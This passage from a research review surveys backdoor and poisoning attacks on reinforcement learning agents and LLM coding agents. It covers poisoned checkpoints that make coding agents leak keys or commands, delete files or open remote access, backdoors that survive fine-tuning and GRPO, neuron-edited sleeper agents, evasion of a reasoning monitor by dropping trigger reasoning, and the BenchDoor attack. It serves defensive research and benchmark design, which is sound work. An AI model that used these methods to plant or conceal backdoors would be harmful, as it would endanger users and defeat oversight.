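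Adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating at programming tasks, each with an instruction to care only about passing the grader. When given that instruction after training, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 7% of the time, about as often as before training. When clean examples without the instruction made up 80% of the data, the rate rose to 16%.

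Their explanation is that the instruction and the task always appear together in the poisoned examples, so training on those examples links the bad behaviour mainly to the task. The clean examples show the same kind of task without the bad behaviour, which leaves the instruction as the best predictor of it. The effect is modest, and the experiments used small models and specially built datasets. Still, it means that a low poisoning rate doesn't always indicate a weaker attack, and that checking each dataset separately could miss a backdoor that appears only when a developer combines the datasets. A statement of budget should therefore give the kind of clean data and the training stage at which the researchers measured success, as well as the two numbers already needed for image poisoning.

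### Poisoned checkpoints for coding agents

An attacker who publishes a checkpoint can use as much poisoned data as they like, but the developer may then train the model further. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) tests whether this removes the backdoor. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes a software-engineering agent send a file of passwords and keys to the attacker, then applied clean fine-tuning followed by GRPO. They also built PersistBD, which, before release, strengthens the backdoor and reduces its conflict with clean training.

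Before the developer's training, the ordinary backdoor worked on 100% of triggered inputs at every model size. The table shows how often each version worked afterwards.

| Model size | Ordinary, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after GRPO | PersistBD, after fine-tuning | PersistBD, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

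Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning hardly changed what was left. Zhan and colleagues add that it sometimes strengthened the backdoor. When the trigger was placed early in the task, the share of triggered inputs that activated the backdoor in the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12% after reinforcement learning. The test used only 100 triggered inputs, so this increase could easily be chance.

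The largest model's drop in performance would also have made the backdoor easier to suspect. The original model solved 33.7% of a set of real software problems, but planting the ordinary backdoor cut this to 6.7%, and the score never recovered. Zhan and colleagues describe PersistBD's performance on ordinary tasks as comparable to that of the model with the ordinary backdoor, not the original.

Microsoft's security researchers have warned developers about the same supply chain. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Minnich and two other contributors also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a detailed experiment with poisoned checkpoints. The team fine-tuned two recent open models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, on a mixture of clean and poisoned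 coding sessions. The backdoors deleted the user's working files, leaked every command the user ran, or opened the machine to remote control.

Here the attacker also runs the reinforcement learning, to repair the damage poisoning does to the model's coding skill. The table shows results for the backdoor that leaks commands. The middle columns give average scores on two sets of coding tasks.

| Model | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success rate |
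|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, clean | 31.0% | 42.9% | – |
| 4 billion, poisoned | 24.1% | 38.1% | 94.8% |
| 4 billion, after GRPO | 35.6% | 40.9% | 96.2% |
| 9 billion, clean | 40.9% | 54.3% | – |
| 9 billion, poisoned | 35.8% | 47.4% | 84.1% |
| 9 billion, after GRPO | 36.5% | 47.3% | 83.8% |

Syros and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning recovers most or all of the lost skill. This holds for the smaller model, but the larger one regained almost nothing unless one excludes tasks on which it ran out of time. The smaller model scored higher than the clean version on TerminalBench-Lite, but the comparison is uneven because the clean version didn't get the extra reinforcement learning.

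The backdoor partly depended on the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and runs its commands. The poisoned sessions came from Claude Code, where the attack worked 97.0% of the time on the smaller model and 91.0% on the larger. Under Codex CLI, which offers different tools, the rates fell to 37.3% and 63.0%.

### Why reinforcement learning leaves the backdoor alone

In 2024, Anthropic researchers found that backdoors in chat models could survive reinforcement learning meant to make the models safe. The 2026 studies extend this finding to agents trained on checkable tasks. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the file-path backdoor stood at 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after GRPO.

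The likely reason is that clean tasks don't contain the trigger. The agent almost never runs the malicious command during this training, so the command never receives a low reward that would make it less likely. Even if the trigger did appear, an agent that finished its task and also ran the command would pass the tests and receive the full reward, because the tests check only the result, which the command doesn't change.

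These training runs were short, though. Hu and colleagues used only 200 tasks, and Syros and colleagues used at most 22 training steps. Leading developers use far more reinforcement learning, and the effect of that much training on these backdoors is unknown.

### What a defender can do

Hu and colleagues recommend choosing pretraining sources carefully, but expect filters to miss some poison. They put more weight on checking commands before they run, giving the agent few permissions, isolating it from the rest of the machine, and asking a person to approve risky steps. These measures don't require the defender to know the trigger, but the study didn't test them.

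*Agents of Chaos* (2026), in a review of attacks on AI agents, notes that signatures and lineage records make a model's supply chain more transparent but do not show that the model behaves safely. A poisoned checkpoint can have a valid signature, because the signature proves only who published it.

Defenders can also inspect the model itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents research towards a scanner that would do this. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the research identified three signs of a poisoned model: it concentrates on the trigger in isolation while its output becomes much less random, it tends to reveal memorised poisoning data, and it reacts to approximate versions of the trigger. The drop in randomness may be harder to see in a backdoor like the one Hu and colleagues planted, which fired in only about half of single answers.

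Attackers can also insert a backdoor without training. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons could turn a capable agent model into a sleeper agent, much as InfrectroRL did with Atari policies. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that the technique is called Lazarus. Microsoft also found that leading AI agents could spot the unusual edits, but this doesn't show that they could find a backdoor that ordinary training had spread through the weights.

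The agent's written reasoning may also contain signs of a backdoor. When Syros and colleagues removed the reasoning about the trigger from their poisoned examples, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar code fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning might therefore catch the version of the attack that includes reasoning about the trigger. But even when trained without it, the larger model obeyed the trigger 60.9% of the time on familiar kinds of task, so these signs may not always be present.

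### Which lessons carry over from game-playing agents

The trigger is an ordinary file path, which is in-distribution like the missing Breakout tile and the lava cross, so input cleaning is unlikely to stop it. Good performance without the trigger is again poor evidence of safety, and further clean training does not reliably remove the backdoor, as was also true for BAFFLE and SCAB.

No comparable experiment has tested the theory of reward poisoning on these agents. The 2026 experiments planted their backdoors through text, example sessions or edited weights, not through an outsider's false rewards. An attacker who controlled a task's checker could give a reward of 1, which is within the usual limits, to any attempt that contained the target command. Because the checker scores the whole attempt at once, the attacker wouldn't need SleeperNets' correction for later rewards.

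The harder problem would be getting the agent to try the command. If none of the 16 attempts in a group contains it, the false reward never applies and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. Q-Incept avoids this problem in games by relabelling a recorded action. It is an open question whether a similar trick would work on a language model, where the action is a long string of tokens whose probabilities the training code recalculates.

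## What the cases share, and what a common benchmark would need

The table compares the main tests of backdoors in agents. "Runs" counts training runs with different random seeds. The last column shows whether the researchers tried an attack designed to get past a particular defence.

| Test | Attacker controls | Trigger | Environments | Learning algorithm | Reward limits | Runs | Main measures | Adaptive attack |
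|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL, 2019 | Training steps | Patch on the screen | 5 Atari games | A3C | All rewards within ±1 | – | Success rate, survival time | No |
| BAFFLE, 2022 | Stored dataset | Altered input | 4 simulations | 9 offline algorithms | – | – | Return with and without trigger | No |
| SleeperNets, 2024 | Stored episodes | Patch, false sensor readings | 6 games and simulations | PPO | None | 3 | Success rate, benign return | No |
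| Q-Incept, 2025 | Stored episodes, including actions | Patch or altered input | 7 games and simulations | PPO, one test with DQN | Yes | 5 | Success rate, benign return | Yes, against input projection |
| Daze, 2026 | Simulator | Patch, extra input, object in camera view | 9 games and simulations | PPO, some TD3 and DQN | Apparently none for rival attacks | 5 | Success rate, benign return | No |
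| SCAB, 2025 | Practice opponent | Opponent's moves | 3 two-player Atari games | PPO, DQN | No false rewards | – | Success rate, return | No |
| TrojAI agent rounds, 2023–24 | Whole training process | Rescaled input, in-distribution patterns | 4 simulations | PPO, OPAC² | – | 1,912 agents | AUROC, cross-entropy | No |
| Ma and colleagues, 2026 | Training or retraining | False sensor readings | 9 simulations | Mainly PPO | Apparently none | 3 | Success rate, benign return | No |
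| *BehaviorGuard*, 2026 | Whole training process | Patch, sequences, other agents' moves | 9 games and simulations | Several | In one comparison | Not given | Return or win rate, recovery | No |
| Pretraining poisoning, 2026 | Web text | File path, rare string | Command-line tasks | DPO, GRPO | No false rewards | 3 | Share of requests that produce the command | No |

No two rows match in every column that could affect the result. A gap between two published scores could therefore come from the attack, the task, the reward limits or several of these. Most attack papers leave out defences, and most defence papers test against TrojDRL and BackdooRL, from 2019 and 2021. Adaptive attacks are rare, although BIRD and PolicyGuard also test a few.

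### One name, several measures

The same name can also refer to different measures in different tests. In their Q-Incept experiments, Rathbun and colleagues calculate the attack success rate by averaging the probability that the policy gives to the target action. In *BehaviorGuard*, the agent always takes its most probable action unless the defence intervenes. An agent that gives the target action a probability of 0.6 in every triggered state would score 60% by the first method, but it would take the target action in all of those states if it always chose its most probable action.

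When actions are numerical, the score also depends on how close an action must be to the target to count as a success. In the Daze experiments, Rathbun and colleagues accept any action within 0.2 of the target, while Ma and colleagues use 0.05 on most tasks. If the target is −1, an action of −0.9 meets the first threshold but not the second. Both studies include tasks called Hopper and Half Cheetah, but one uses the MuJoCo simulator and the other uses PyBullet.

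A common benchmark would also need a common scale for harm. The scale that Ma and colleagues use for benign return would suit triggered agents, except that it counts anything worse than a random policy as 0. On Pendulum, the trigger lowers the return from −138 to −1,379, about level with a random policy's −1,410. On the landing task, it makes the agent far worse than random. If a random policy scores 0 and the same agent without the trigger scores 1, the triggered agent scores 0.02 on Pendulum and −1.69 on the landing task. A cut-off at 0 would make the two agents look almost equally harmful.

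Some published figures also seem to come from the wrong experiment. In the Daze paper, Rathbun and colleagues list Q-Incept's benign returns on four Atari games at a poisoning rate of 0.3%. All four, including their standard deviations, are identical to the Q-Incept paper's figures for 0.1% or 0.05%. On Pacman, the Daze paper lists a return of 457 for Q-Incept and 592 for Daze. The Q-Incept paper's figure for 0.3% is 583, which would close nearly all of the gap. A public store of raw results from every run would make such errors easy to find.

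### The nearest existing tests

No published benchmark appears to cover both attacks and defences for reinforcement learning agents, the way BackdoorBench does for image classifiers. TrojAI covered many detectors but only one basic attack, and Ma and colleagues covered four attacks but no defences. *BehaviorGuard* lists eight defences side by side, but many of the scores seem to be converted from results in older papers.

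In their chapter on repairing models, Reese and colleagues call for benchmarks that test whether attacks transfer between domains and how much they depend on the model and its data.

### Tracks for different attackers

A benchmark would first need a rule for which attacks to compare with each other. *Plan2Cleanse* divides most attacks by whether the trigger is another agent's behaviour or a change to the observation. This puts BackdooRL, whose attacker trains the whole policy, in the same group as SCAB, whose attacker supplies only an opponent. Grouping attacks by what the attacker can access would be fairer, and five tracks would cover most of them.

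| Track | The attacker may change | The attacker may not change |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Stored observations, actions and rewards | The victim's training code |
| Simulator | Observations and the results of actions | Rewards |
| Partner | The other agent's legal moves | The victim's observations, rewards and code |
| Training machine | Stored steps | The victim's training code |
| Finished policy | The weights, by retraining or editing | The defender's data and environment |

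Each track would also specify what the defender has, such as clean observations, a simulator or a set of known clean and poisoned agents. A defence that needs a trusted simulator could not enter the simulator track, where the only simulator may be malicious.

A common benchmark would limit rewards wherever the attacker can write them. The limits in the Q-Incept experiments could differ from run to run, so the benchmark could publish a fixed minimum and maximum reward for each task. It would report results without limits in a separate table, mainly for comparison with older papers.

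### Environments, algorithms and triggers

The seven tasks from the Q-Incept paper would be a reasonable start for a common benchmark. They range from Breakout, which all three attacks poisoned almost perfectly, to Highway Merge, where none exceeded 62%. Breakout is still useful for checking the software, because an attack that fails there probably has a bug. Adding a robot with both a camera and a distance sensor would test triggers that affect only part of what the agent observes.

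The benchmark should train agents with at least PPO and DQN, and the dataset track also needs an offline algorithm such as CQL. Some agents should use layer normalisation or SAM, since Ma and colleagues found that such additions can weaken or strengthen a backdoor.

Each attack that can use any trigger should plant an artificial patch in half its agents and an in-distribution trigger in the other half. A defence that handles only the patch would then score poorly on half of them. The test should also include patterns that resemble the trigger. Similarly, when training image classifiers, TrojAI's evaluators often put the trigger on pictures of the wrong class and kept the correct label, so that the model learned the exact condition for the backdoor. The benchmark could count how often a near miss activates an agent's backdoor.

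The benchmark should include some agents poisoned without a trigger. For these agents, the measures would be how often they follow the attacker's chosen policy in ordinary play and how much return they lose. A defence that searches for a trigger has nothing to find in these agents, even though their policies are poisoned.

The clean agents should include some mediocre ones. If every clean agent played well, a detector could score highly by flagging poor players. False alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI, and Reese and colleagues report that many were ordinary classification errors.

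### Budgets and scores

A poisoning rate can mislead unless it is reported with the number of altered steps. Q-Incept altered more steps on Frogger than on Highway Merge, even though its poisoning rate was 0.3% on Frogger and 10% on Highway Merge. Highway Merge trains for only 100,000 steps, so 10% is 10,000 steps. Frogger, like the other Atari games, trains for at least 10 million, so 0.3% is at least 30,000.

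The count of poisoned steps should include every step the attacker alters. On Half Cheetah, Rathbun and colleagues give Daze's poisoning rate as 1%, the share of steps with the trigger. The simulator scrambled the agent's actions on another 2%. Over 2 million steps, the total is about 60,000 altered steps instead of 20,000.

A common benchmark would need to score detectors on both AUROC and cross-entropy. Suppose a detector gives every poisoned agent a 0.51 probability of being poisoned and every clean one 0.50. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, because every poisoned agent ranks above every clean one. But its cross-entropy is 0.68, barely better than the 0.69 for always answering 0.5, and a buyer judging a single agent would learn almost nothing from the detector. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024), which reports both measures on TrojAI's models, calls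 cross-entropy the strictly more difficult one.

For defences that repair or override a policy, the main scores would be the attack success rate and the agent's return with and without the trigger. Combining these three scores into one can hide which of them is poor.

### How many runs a ranking needs

At a poisoning rate of 0.1% on Pacman, Rathbun and colleagues report a success rate of 60.1% for Q-Incept, with a standard deviation of 46.1 points over five runs. SleeperNets scored 42.7%, with a standard deviation of 41.4. The uncertainty of each average is its standard error:

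standard error = standard deviation / √(number of runs)

Q-Incept: 46.1 / √5 ≈ 21 points

SleeperNets: 41.4 / √5 ≈ 19 points

The gap between the averages is 17.4 points, with a standard error of √(20.6² + 18.5²), or about 28. Chance could easily produce a gap of this size, so these runs are not enough to rank the two attacks. TrojDRL, at 48.9% with a standard deviation of 30.3, can't be distinguished from either.

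For a gap of this size to be about twice its standard error, each attack would need roughly 49 runs with the same spread. This figure is rough because five runs give a poor estimate of the spread. As with SleeperNets on the trading task, a spread this wide suggests that the attack worked almost completely in some runs and hardly at all in others. The average doesn't show this, so a benchmark should also report the share of runs in which the attack worked.

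Most comparisons would need far fewer runs. At 0.3% on the same game, Q-Incept reached 100% in every run, while SleeperNets averaged 11.3% with a standard deviation of 6.9. Five runs are plenty to detect a difference that large. The organisers could start with five runs for every comparison and add more only where the ranking is still unclear.

### What it would cost

A modest first version might test five attacks on seven environments, with two learning algorithms and five runs of each combination:

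5 × 7 × 2 × 5 = 350 poisoned policies

350 × 6 defences = 2,100 evaluations

It would also need clean agents. One for each environment, algorithm and run adds 70 policies and 420 evaluations.

One objection is that few teams would have enough computing time for this, and every new attack or task would add to the total. Abad and colleagues needed more than 170 days of computing for their image experiments. Training agents is also slow. On Rathbun and colleagues' desktop, a Q\*bert run of 15 million steps would take about 4 hours under SleeperNets and nearly 6 under Q-Incept. If every policy took 5 hours, training 350 of them on one such machine would take about 73 days.

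The defences could take even longer. In *BehaviorGuard*, testing BIRD, SHINE, input projection and BehaviorGuard took about 11 hours in total, and SHINE accounted for over 60% of that. It is unclear whether these times are for one task or for all four together. Testing 350 policies on one graphics card would take about 166 days if the times are for one task, or 41 days if they are for all four.

These estimates leave out failed attempts. TrojAI's evaluators used 1,912 agents and had another 985 left over from three of their four reinforcement learning rounds. Some of the leftover agents had not learned their task well enough, and others were not needed.

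A well-funded laboratory or a group of universities could still manage this much computing. At the higher estimate, training and testing would take about eight months on one machine, or roughly two weeks on 16. Ma and colleagues ran their 14,664 cases on a single server with ten graphics cards, although their networks were much smaller. Most of the work has to be done only once. If the organisers publish the policies and the existing results, the designer of a new defence has to run only that defence. Testing 350 policies at BehaviorGuard's speed would take about eight and a half days on one card, even by the higher estimate.

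### Overfitting and determined attackers

Once a benchmark becomes the standard, people design for it. TrojAI's best detectors for agents, for example, learned from known examples, so they may have picked up signs of the evaluators' method of inserting backdoors more than general signs of a backdoor. Hiding the test agents couldn't prevent this, since they carried the same kind of backdoor as the public ones.

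An agent benchmark would therefore have to hold back whole attacks as well as individual agents. For example, designers could develop a defence on TrojDRL and SleeperNets, and the organisers could score it on Q-Incept and on policies with edited weights. The organisers would need to replace the hidden attacks regularly, because every published score reveals a little about them. They could still test old defences on attacks invented later if they adopted a rule from TrojAI's official rounds, which required software that could retrain itself on a new set of models.

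A more serious objection is that average scores are a poor measure of how well a defence works against an attacker who can choose which attack to use. Suppose defence A reduces four attacks to a success rate of 0% but leaves a fifth at 100%, while defence B leaves all five at 25%. A has the better average, 20% against 25%, but an attacker who knows which defence is in use would succeed every time against A and a quarter of the time against B. The benchmark should therefore report each defence's worst result beside its average. The worst of many noisy results will often look bad by chance, so the organisers should repeat that test with new runs before publishing the result.

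Even the worst result covers only attacks that someone has already thought of, so no fixed set of attacks would have included the one that defeated input projection. Rathbun and colleagues ran the same cleaning procedure on an ordinary checkerboard and trained the agent to respond to what remained. The defence then turned the original checkerboard into the working trigger.

The benchmark needs a stage in which attackers study the submitted defences and have a set amount of time and computing power to beat them. This stage is hard to run well because it depends on skilled people who are willing to try hard. If they give up early, a weak defence will look strong, so each result should state how many days the attackers spent and what they tried. A defence that passes may still have a weakness that other attackers would find.

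### Can unlike attacks be compared?

Some attackers differ so much that a common score may be meaningless. SleeperNets can't work without changing rewards, while Daze never sees them. In the Daze paper, Rathbun and colleagues concede that a direct comparison is impossible because no other attack works without access to rewards. They gave each older attack the settings that suited it best, and found that raising the older attacks' poisoning rates didn't help and often lowered the agent's benign return. They acknowledge that the comparison is still not perfectly fair.

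The tracks would solve part of this problem, since each attack would be ranked only against others with the same access. Some tracks would have few entries at first. The simulator track might contain only Daze and simple variations of it, so a ranking there would be of little use until other researchers added entries.

Differences between attacks are useful, however, for testing defences. Someone who downloads a finished policy often can't know whether the poison came from a dataset, a simulator or an edited weight file. A defence that inspects or monitors the policy has to cope with all of these, so testing it on agents from every track is fair and realistic. Differing threat models are therefore a problem mainly for ranking attacks.

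### Whether to release the attacks

A good benchmark would also be a collection of working attacks, with their best settings already found. Someone with little expertise could use it to plant a backdoor and check in advance which defences would miss it. Researchers disagree about how much to release. Ma and colleagues published their code, as did Rathbun and colleagues for Q-Incept and Daze. But Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, withheld their poisoned datasets and review every request for their code.

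Withholding attacks that are already public would achieve little. The new risk comes from unpublished attacks and from settings tuned against particular defences. The organisers could release the poisoned policies, which defence designers need most, while keeping the newest attack code and the triggers private. TrojAI did something similar by publishing its training models and hiding its test models. But outsiders need the code to check an attack, and published results in this field contain enough errors to make such checks valuable. Releasing the code after a fixed delay, or to approved reviewers, would be a reasonable compromise.

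### When the benchmark carries the poison

The same paper from October 2026 also describes how a benchmark can itself spread a backdoor. Developers often train on data they expect to improve their benchmark scores. In a BenchDoor attack, the attacker supplies data that raises the score but also plants a backdoor. The attacker may control the benchmark itself or only a separate training set.

Wu, Hong and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions, tweet sentiment classification, and harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse. They tested five ways the poison could reach the developer, giving 30 combinations of model, task and route. The poisoning rate was 2% to 10%, depending on the task. The benchmark score rose in every combination, and the attack success rate was between 82% and 100%.

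The most worrying result is that an attacker doesn't need access to the test. When only the training data was poisoned, scores still rose by 2 to 37 points, and the backdoor worked at least 92% of the time. For two of the three tasks, however, the comparison was with a model that had no extra training, so the gain doesn't show that the poisoned data was better than a clean version of the same data. A developer who had both might have no reason to choose the poisoned version.

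In other tests, the developer trained on test questions that another language model had rewritten, leaving out rewrites that were too similar to the originals. The backdoor still worked at least 90% of the time. Its survival depended on the trigger, since rewriting removed all rare words and almost all invisible characters but kept the way the answer options were labelled and nearly always kept the question's topic. With DPO preference training, the attack's success rate was at most 30%.

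Two standard filters, one that flags unusually unlikely text and one that flags examples the model learns badly, caught almost none of the poison. The second filter's AUROC was between 0 and 0.03, which means that the model had learned the poisoned examples better than nearly all the clean ones. A filter that flagged unusually well-learned examples would have separated them almost perfectly. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that reversing the filters may help, though an attacker could adapt to that too.

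The evidence covers only language tasks, with one run per combination. The researchers leave agents to future work, but they cite another 2026 study, by Roesner and Kohno, in which poisoned benchmarks led coding agents to write vulnerable code without changing the underlying model.

A benchmark for poisoned agents would be an attractive target for this kind of attack, because people would download its simulators, recorded episodes and finished policies trusting the organisers. Some of those policies would contain deliberate backdoors, and someone could mistakenly use one as the starting point for a real system. Clear labels and a ban on training deployed agents from benchmark files would reduce that risk.

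The supposedly clean files need at least as much care, because several defences use clean observations to learn what is normal, and input projection can fail when some of those observations contain the trigger. Two organisations could each build the environments from inspected source code and record their own clean episodes. If a defence worked with one set of recordings and failed with the other, the organisers would know which files to examine.
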